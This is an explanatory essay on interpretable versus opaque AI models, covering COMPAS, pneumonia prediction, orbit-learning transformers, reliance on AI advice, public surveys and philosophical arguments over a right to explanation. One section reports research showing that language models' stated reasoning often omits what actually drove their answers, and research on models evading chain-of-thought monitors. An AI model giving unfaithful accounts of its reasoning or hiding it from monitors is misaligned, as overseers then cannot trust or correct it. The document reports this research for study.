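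Even an imitation that always gives the same output as the original model may compute it differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to forecast whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS may use them in a more complicated way than the journalists' model could capture. If so, race would help a model imitate the scores even if COMPAS did not use race as an input, though this would not show that the scores are fair.

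Some explanations leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the model's output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a husky, one meant to explain why the picture might show a husky and the other why it might show a flute. The maps show which pixels mattered, but not how the model used them to choose between a husky and a flute.

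Rudin also gives an example that partly supports post-hoc explanations. Researchers found that a neural network for reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. She thinks they would certainly have noticed this with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". Even an imperfect explanation can therefore reveal a fault, but a model may still have faults when its explanation looks reassuring.

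### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin proposes building interpretable models from the start instead, at least for high-stakes decisions. These models show accurately how they produce a forecast, and they make it easier to account for facts that aren't in the data. The COMPAS score, for instance, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits it, which they could see at once in an interpretable model.

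Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Many people assume that more complicated models are more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this is always so, particularly for data in tables with meaningful columns. Her main example is a model that a computer derived from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

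- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence against complicated models in general. COMPAS isn't a product of machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

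Caruana and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they compared their readable model with opaque ones built from the same data. They forecast pneumonia deaths and also which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For the second forecast, they used almost 4,000 pieces of information on each of 195,901 patients. The table shows each model's AUC on patients whose data was not used to build it.

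| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Separate curves plus pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted decision trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model with separate curves was the most accurate on the pneumonia task and practically tied for first on hospital readmission. But the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so nobody could check them all. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at the few terms that mattered most for a particular patient. That helps a doctor understand one forecast, but a dangerous pattern like the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed in the other terms.

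A larger comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025), also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It tested seven additive models of this kind against seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets.

Choosing a readable model can still reduce accuracy in a particular case. The 1990s project chose logistic regression over neural networks, although its AUC on one dataset was 0.77 rather than 0.86. Readable models are also much harder to build for images, where Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have brought major gains in accuracy. She thinks designers can make even these networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. For tabular data, it makes sense to try a readable model first and measure what, if anything, an opaque one adds.

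### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

When a model predicts extremely well, people may assume that it has learned how the world works. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this assumption with planets. In the 17th century, Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately without knowing why they moved that way. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. The force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, is:

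F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then trained it a little further on a different task, predicting the force on each planet, with 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. If the model had already learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. After training it more on simulated systems, they used software to find the formula that best described the model's predictions in five different samples. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they gave a simple method the true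 masses, positions and velocities instead, the software recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a set of rules of thumb rather than one general law. In a small test, they also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) orbits with only a few of the forces filled in. Most of the results were poor, though the researchers hadn't told the models that the numbers were forces.

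Two later papers dispute what the main result means. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed knowledge the model already had. They left a model's internal values unchanged and checked whether a simple weighted sum of them could recover the force. Their results had a correlation above 0.90 with Newton's law, compared with about 0.05 after extra training. But a model can contain information it doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection to such tests, and examined how a model behaves on new tasks instead.

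In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the transformer's design was at fault. The transformer treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how much of a planet's past the model received. They then looked for forces and the dimensions of ellipses among the model's internal values. The table shows how well they could recover each, measured by R².

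| Positions the model received | Forces (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| The last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| The last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models that received more positions predicted better, and their method resembled Kepler's. Fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to small errors than calculating a force from two. As in Shmueli's work, the model closer to the true mechanism predicted worse, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the model that captured less of Newton's law.

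That would be the right choice for an astronomer who only needs to know where to point a telescope. But an engineer who wants to push an asteroid off course has to know how it responds to a force, which she can't learn from a curve fitted to its past positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect models that represent forces to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

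### The reasons a language model gives

If you ask a language model why it recommended one job applicant over another, it will produce reasons in plain English. Those reasons don't by themselves make post-hoc methods unnecessary, because they are another output of the same opaque model, and researchers have to test whether they describe what produced the recommendation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when they added the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned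 the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

This is a good test because it uses an intervention, so the researchers didn't have to guess the cause from how convincing the reasoning was.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the answer was correct. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, adding the ones and carrying, which it had not used.

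Written reasoning may be more reliable when a model can't solve a problem without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks they could only do by writing out the steps. That finding doesn't cover a short answer with a reason attached, because the model could have produced the answer without the reason.

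Even a completely accurate account would explain only why the model gave its output. An applicant's degree might be the true reason a model recommended her, even though people with that degree were no better at the job.

### Do explanations help people use advice?

Researchers have run many experiments in which a model advises people who make the final decision. Adding explanations has sometimes improved those decisions a little, mainly by making people follow the advice more often. There is much less evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

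To separate these effects, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people for a decision before and after they saw the model's advice. They measured how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. In an experiment with 200 participants, explanations increased the switches to correct advice but had no clear effect on how often people kept their right answers.

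A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

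Explanations can improve decisions without improving people's judgement. Suppose people follow 70% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, and explanations raise both figures by five percentage points. The table shows how many of 100 decisions are right, assuming that people who reject correct advice are always wrong and people who reject wrong advice are always right.

| How often the advice is correct | Right decisions without explanations | Right decisions with explanations |
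|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 67 |
| 40% | 52 | 51 |

The same explanations help when the model is accurate and do harm when it is inaccurate, so an experiment with an accurate model can make them look more useful than they are.

When a language model explained its answers, people relied more on both the correct and the incorrect ones, according to the account in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) of the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking closely whether they are accurate or consistent.

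People who look at evidence may be more cautious about relying on a model than people who look at explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the model's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, so people who already distrusted the model may have been more likely to consult the evidence.

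*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with a model did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and explanations of the model's output made no significant difference. Combinations did better when people alone were more accurate than the model, perhaps because they were then better at judging when to follow it.

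A more accurate model may even make people less careful, and its forecast is less useful if they stop contributing what only they know. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters job applications to assess with help from models of different quality. The recruiters with the better model made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to accept the model's recommendation automatically.

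*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews many such experiments and argues that explanations help when they let people check whether the advice is correct, which most do not. For example, seeing which words led a model to call a hotel review fake doesn't let a reader tell whether the review is fake. A lawyer can check a model's advice about a contract if it cites a clause, because the lawyer can read that clause.

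Doctors could similarly check the asthma rule against what they knew about asthma and intensive care. They did so before anyone used the model, and had time to find out why the pattern was there. Most people in the advice experiments had to judge one recommendation after another, which makes it much harder to discover that a model has learned something dangerous.

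## What people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

A model that people can follow is sometimes as accurate as an opaque one, so hospitals and employers don't always have to choose between accuracy and explanation. When they do, it isn't clear what the people affected would want. A patient might prefer the diagnosis most likely to be right, while a rejected job applicant might want to know the reason. Researchers have asked members of the public to make this choice, mostly in surveys about imaginary systems. The answers depend a great deal on whether people are told that getting an explanation means accepting lower accuracy.

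### Explanations with and without a cost

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first three, participants read short descriptions of what AI systems do, from reviewing parole cases to organising photographs. They rated how important it was for each system to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). A system counted as explainable if someone could describe in non-technical terms how it reached its decisions.

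The average rating was 3.70 in a sample that matched the US population by age, gender and race, and 3.68 in a similar British sample. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses, such as reviewing parole cases, than for low-stakes ones, such as sorting photographs. Those uses also differ in many other ways, so the fourth study varied the stakes within the same decision. For example, a system might allocate vaccine for a mild flu or a deadly one, with plenty of vaccine or very little. High stakes raised the rated importance of explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

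The fifth study described models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People rated explanation as slightly less important for the more accurate models, but the average rating never fell below 3.72.

In these ratings, participants could call both accuracy and explanation extremely important. In the last two studies, the researchers used a slider to make people choose. One end stood for an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other for one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The middle scored 0, with negative scores towards the accurate end and positive scores towards the explainable end. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a sample of 1,344 that matched the US population, so on average people gave up some explanation for accuracy. They did so slightly more when stakes were high or resources scarce, the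 same conditions that had made explanation seem more important.

This preference was weak. Judging by the published statistics, answers in the larger sample had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average was less than a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle. Many people must have put the slider on the explainable side. High stakes moved the average by only 0.28 and scarcity by 0.15. In a further experiment, which didn't mention that stakes and supplies could vary, scarcity no longer made a significant difference.

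The result is also hard to use because the ends of the slider are extreme. Few people would want an AI that is not at all accurate, however well its decisions could be explained. The average of −0.32 therefore doesn't show whether a hospital's patients would give up two percentage points of accuracy for a readable model. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

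### Two citizens' juries

Members of a citizens' jury hear evidence and discuss it before they answer. In February 2019, organisers held one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The results appear in a paper by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. After hearing from expert witnesses, the jurors considered three imaginary systems:

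- System A is less accurate than a human expert and explains its decisions fully.
- System B is as accurate as a human expert and shows which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C is more accurate than a human expert and explains nothing.

They voted anonymously on which system to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision that involved judging who would reoffend. The table shows the share of the 36 votes that each system received.

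| Decision | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Kidney transplant | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and prevent the waste of donated kidneys. They had heard that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won".

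Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. They thought an explanation would help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they hoped an explanation would help offenders change, and they worried that the data were subjective or biased. Some doubted that a computer could judge a person's potential to reoffend. Others pointed out that human decisions are often biased too, and that AI might correct this.

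The jurors mostly wanted explanations when someone could act on them. A patient can do little with an account of how a computer read her brain scan, but an applicant can work on a weakness before applying elsewhere. But even a full explanation from System A might identify something that, like Maya's missing landline, isn't a real weakness.

The lottery comparison also covers only the patient who gets the kidney. A patient who is repeatedly passed over is in much the same position as a rejected applicant, and might have the same reasons to want an explanation.

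Almost nine in ten jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website offering £500 for the week. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and existing views on automation. The juries were therefore more representative than most groups of volunteers, but people who are free and willing to spend five days on a jury may still be unusual. The percentages are also imprecise because there were only 36 jurors. In the recruitment case, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B.

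The choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between medicine and the other two cases. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. For the others, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. The organisers also invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. To get any explanation of a stroke diagnosis, jurors had to give up a system that was better than a human expert, whereas a real hospital might be able to offer an explanation with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

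### Choosing a system for an organisation

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 online participants to imagine choosing one of three AI systems for an organisation. They told participants that the fully transparent system was right 75% of the time, the partly transparent one 85%, and the one with no transparency 95%. Each participant chose for one setting: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, assessing borrowers or deciding which offenders to offer a place in a rehabilitation programme.

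As in the juries, people favoured accuracy more in medicine. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high for the eye disease as for hiring or lending, and 1.7 times as high as for criminal justice. But the preference was far weaker than among the jurors. For participants who saw error rates and did not expect to justify their choice, the paper's statistical model implies these shares:

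| Setting | 75% accurate, fully transparent | 85% accurate, partly transparent | 95% accurate, not transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Hiring | 39% | 34% | 27% |

So even for a medical diagnosis, about a quarter of people would accept five times as many errors for full transparency. The jurors may have favoured accuracy more because they had spent days hearing evidence, whereas this survey took about seven minutes. The jurors also knew that System A was worse than a human expert. Hunsicker and colleagues instead told participants that all three systems were already in use for similar tasks, which could make 75% accuracy sound good enough.

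Half the participants saw accuracy rates and half saw the equivalent error rates, such as "5% errors" instead of "95% accurate". Hunsicker and colleagues expected the error rates to lead more people to choose the most accurate system, but found no significant effect on which system people chose. Participants who had seen accuracy rates did trust the system more afterwards and considered it more competent, by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A company could therefore make its product seem slightly more trustworthy by reporting its accuracy rate instead of its error rate.

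Participants who expected to have to justify their choice seemed to lean towards accuracy, but the researchers did not rely on this result because it depended on whom they excluded. The setting, the wording and the need to justify the choice together accounted for only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who generally trust automated systems were more likely to choose accuracy, and people who enjoy exploring technology were more likely to choose transparency. But the researchers measured these traits after the choice, so the choice may have influenced the answers.

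### What job seekers and patients say

A more recent survey put people in the position of the person being judged. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which they would rather be evaluated by. In this conjoint experiment, the features of each system varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

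| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human will review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

An explanation therefore mattered less than half as much as the large cut in errors. If the effects simply add up, people would choose an unexplained system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants over an explained one that wrongly rejects 30% about 66% of the time. If the explained system wrongly rejects 20%, they would choose the unexplained one only about 51% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn against treating their results as exchange rates, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they do suggest that people's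 choices depend on how much accuracy they must give up for an explanation. A slider with useless systems at one end can't show this.

Job seekers valued explanations about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. This counts against the idea that people want explanations only to catch errors, since they would then value explanations more when the system made more errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that people value fair procedures partly because they show respect. The right to a human review followed the same pattern, and for that they also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that people may have taken the right as a sign that the system was more accurate than the survey stated. Job seekers could have read the offer of an explanation the same way.

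Some evidence suggests that people bring beliefs about real-world performance to surveys. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, asked roughly 9,000 Americans to choose who should make decisions on bail and bank loans. On average, people preferred a human to an algorithm with the same results. This preference came from the many respondents who believed that humans do better in the real world, while a group of roughly equal size believed that algorithms do. The experiment did not include explanations, but people who think an explained system is safer might likewise choose it for the accuracy they expect from it.

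Some surveys seem to show that patients put explanation ahead of accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability carried more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). About 42% of the patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions. But when a survey compares features, the weight of each one depends on the options offered. If every system on the list is very accurate, accuracy will have little effect on which one people choose.

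Other surveys find strong support for explanation because they don't ask people to give up accuracy for it. According to van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians in one such survey preferred explainable AI. In a survey described in *Position* (2026), 86.6% of participants said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer an AI that reasoned like a human over others that were equally accurate. They had to imagine only one such situation, so we can infer little about how often they would want such a system. Most participants considered accuracy essential, while a little over a quarter considered it essential that an AI decide much as they would.

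What people say may also differ from what they do. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided relying on an AI that recommended jokes when it seemed opaque, even though they knew it did better than humans. Wang's job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers who use it at 3.24. Someone who needs a job may apply whether or not she approves of how the employer will judge her. A better test would be to offer patients a real choice between an opaque diagnostic system and a less accurate one that their doctor could explain. Nussberger and colleagues suggest studying such choices if healthcare providers begin to offer them.

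### Reactions to an unfavourable decision

In nearly all of these studies, people stated a preference without knowing how the decision would turn out for them. Research on workplaces and other organisations suggests that people care more about reasons once they have had bad news. In *To justify or excuse?*, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) combined results from 54 samples. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew, and they helped more when the outcome was unfavourable. Surveys of people who have not yet had a bad outcome may therefore underestimate how much they would want an explanation if they did.

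The kind of explanation also mattered. Shaw and colleagues found that excuses worked better than justifications. An excuse denies full responsibility for a decision, as when a manager says she had to cut pay because the company's biggest customer had left. A justification accepts responsibility but defends the decision, as when she says the cut will pay for new machines.

Experiments with automated decisions have produced similar results. Yurrita and colleagues asked people to imagine that an algorithm had decided on a loan. Participants valued explanations and the chance to contest the decision, but adding a human supervisor did not change how fair they thought it was. Lyons and colleagues found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Wang and colleagues note, however, that most experiments on automated decisions kept the system's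 accuracy fixed. Such experiments can show that an explanation makes a decision easier to accept, but not how many extra mistakes people would tolerate to get one.

Older research, also cited by Wang and colleagues, found that people think a process is fairer if they can give their side, even when it is too late to change the decision. Explanations may have the same effect. If so, a lender could use them to make rejected applicants feel better treated without correcting its mistakes, and applicants who accept a wrong decision are less likely to challenge it.

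A false explanation can also serve as an excuse. When an American hospital system's plan for Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline staff, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". Nussberger and colleagues report that it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone who saw the formula could have worked out why frontline staff had to wait and who had made that decision.

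## Whether those affected by a decision are owed its reasons

Many people want reasons when they are refused a loan, a job or a treatment, but that doesn't show that anyone has a duty to give them. Some philosophers think the person a decision is about has no complaint against an opaque model that makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives. Others think people are entitled to reasons even if the reasons would not change the outcome. A more recent argument is that outcomes are often better when someone can explain the decision.

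### When nobody knows why a treatment works

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should prefer accurate models to less accurate ones that they can explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. For half a century they have used lithium to stabilise mood, and why it works is still uncertain.

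London thinks the evidence that a medical treatment works is often better than the theory of why it works. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this plausible theory was wrong.

He therefore called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy. Suppose 500 people in a screening programme have cancer, and an opaque model finds 460 of them while a readable one finds 440. A hospital that chooses the readable model has to justify missing 20 more cancers.

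The comparison with aspirin only partly supports London's argument. Doctors did not know how aspirin worked, but they did know that taking it relieves pain, which is knowledge of a cause. A model that forecasts well from old records lacks comparable evidence, because nobody has yet seen what happens to patients when doctors use it. London accepts this, and wants hospitals to run trials that measure the effect on patients and to use each model only for the task it was tested on. By that rule, a hospital could have used the pneumonia model to forecast deaths under its usual care, but not to decide which patients with asthma to send home.

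### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is justified in believing an output she can't explain if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. For example, she can trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without following the calculation.

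She still needs evidence that the system is reliable. This can come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, from checking that they aren't an accident of how someone built the model, from its record in use, and from expert judgement. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that this test is stricter than accuracy alone. A system that scored people for criminality from photographs of their faces would fail it even if it did well on test data, because expert knowledge suggests that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

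Durán and Jongsma also doubt that demanding transparency solves the problem. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This objection is good against many post-hoc explanations but weaker against a model simple enough for the doctor to read directly.

They don't think a reason to believe a forecast is enough reason to act on it. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both believe the forecast and are putting safety first. If the parents ask the first doctor for her reasons, she can say she thinks waiting is more dangerous than the side effects. She doesn't have to know how the algorithm works to say this, although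 her answer relies on its forecast.

### Detecting discrimination from outputs

A model that is accurate overall may still treat some groups unfairly. The philosopher Krishnan argued in 2020 that people don't need to look inside the model to address this. As Buijsman reports her view, they can detect bias from the distribution of the model's outcomes and correct it with statistical methods that don't require an explainable model.

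A good test of this claim is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

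The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, because they have less access to care. Suppose it spends $2,000 a year for each condition a White patient has and $1,500 for each condition a Black patient has. A White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four would each cost $6,000. An algorithm that forecast both costs perfectly would give them the same score.

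The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, against 1.2 for White patients. Based on the scores alone, the algorithm seemed to give Black patients slightly more priority, because the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th.

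Krishnan's claim is therefore partly right. The researchers did not need to know how the algorithm combined its inputs, and even a perfectly readable model would have had the same bias if its designers had built it to predict cost. But besides examining the algorithm's outputs, someone had to decide that illness was a fairer standard than cost and obtain data on illness.

Finding out why the bias arose took still more information. Obermeyer and colleagues note that outside researchers can document disparities but usually only guess at their causes, because companies keep their algorithms secret. In this case, the researchers knew what the algorithm's designers had chosen to predict. Obermeyer told the Verge, in an interview quoted in Mic's *Popular health care algorithm shows bias against Black patients, study finds*, that fixing the bias meant changing what the algorithm predicts and required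 no new data or fancier model. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predicting illness instead of cost would still mean selecting patients by risk. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme, and correcting the bias would not test that assumption.

### Planning, objecting and holding power to account

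London thinks explanations are justified only if they improve results. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is being able to represent themselves to decision-makers and navigate a system of rules. Someone might do this before a decision, by working out what she must do to qualify for a benefit, or after it, by challenging a mistake.

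Vredenburgh's argument concerns institutions that have power over people who can't simply choose to leave them. A benefits office is a plausible example. She thinks people subject to these institutions need causal explanations of decisions and normative ones, which concern whether the rules are justified. If the office refuses a woman's claim, the causal explanation might be that her savings were above the limit, and the normative explanation would be the office's reason for having a limit.

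She also argues that the drawbacks of protecting this interest are tolerable, and London would probably disagree. Suppose an opaque system decides 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A system that gives reasons gets 300 wrong, but claimants use the reasons to get half of those mistakes corrected, which leaves 150. Judged by mistakes alone, the opaque system is better. Someone who favours the other system has to think that letting all 10,000 people understand and challenge decisions justifies 50 more uncorrected mistakes. That view is reasonable, but it is harder to hold if each mistake leaves a family without food.

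The philosopher Seth Lazar starts instead from the power that decision-makers have over people. According to Buijsman, Lazar thinks AI systems create new relations of power and intensify old ones, and that power must meet standards of legitimacy even when people use it for the common good. *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a summary from his research group, MINT Research, adds that people in general must be able to know how those who govern them use power, and challenge it if necessary. This suggests that a citizen who has never claimed a benefit could also ask how the office decides. Better forecasts would not resolve her complaint, which is about who has power over claimants and whether anyone can check it.

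Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions. They accept that explanations can be useful, but MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)* reports that they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

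Some cases support them. Suppose the office refuses a claim because it has recorded a brother's income as the claimant's own. If she can see her file and make the office correct it, she may not need to know how the system weighed her income. But Buijsman points out that someone may accept all the facts in her file and still disagree with how the decision-maker reasoned from them. She can't answer that reasoning without knowing what it was.

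Organisations can also publish information about a whole system, such as its purpose, what it predicts and how often it is wrong. Critics could have used this information to object that the health algorithm predicted cost. A patient who learned only which features had lowered her score might have seen nothing wrong. Information about the system doesn't help much, though, when the system is acceptable overall but has made a mistake in one person's case. A right to one kind of information therefore doesn't remove the need for the other.

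### An accurate model and an accurate decision

Hatherley and his co-authors argue that London's own concern for patients can favour interpretable models. Patients benefit from a model only if doctors use it well. Experts often reject a model's advice even after seeing the model perform well, especially if it seems opaque. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate model that doctors understand will sometimes do patients more good, and that always preferring the more accurate black box may be a lethal prejudice too.

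Doctors also want different things from a model. In a study by Cai and colleagues that the paper describes, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, and said it didn't have to be very accurate. They could examine an area better if they knew why the system had chosen it.

This exposes a gap in London's argument, but it doesn't show how often an interpretable model would produce better results. Some doctors might also trust an opaque model once a good trial had shown that it helped patients. Hatherley and his co-authors reply that designers have to consider doctors' preferences even if those preferences are only prejudice, because patients don't benefit from a model that nobody uses. That is sensible advice for designers today, but it is also a reason to try to change doctors' minds.

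Buijsman argues that explanations are often worth having even by the standard of London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma, who all care mainly about whether decisions turn out well. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee an accurate decision. He cites an experiment in which people were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time after receiving advice that was itself right 86% of the time. The advice didn't help mostly because people ignored it. In other experiments, people have followed advice too readily.

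An invented example shows how doctors could make more correct decisions with a less accurate model. Suppose an opaque model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a readable one in 80. Doctors accept 70% of the opaque model's correct advice and 90% of the readable model's, because they can follow its reasoning. They reject half the wrong advice from either. If they get a case wrong whenever they reject correct advice and right whenever they reject wrong advice, they decide 68 cases correctly with the opaque model and 82 with the readable one.

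| Who decides | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with the opaque model | 63 | 5 | 68 |
| Doctor with the readable model | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Readable model alone | – | – | 80 |
| Opaque model alone | – | – | 90 |

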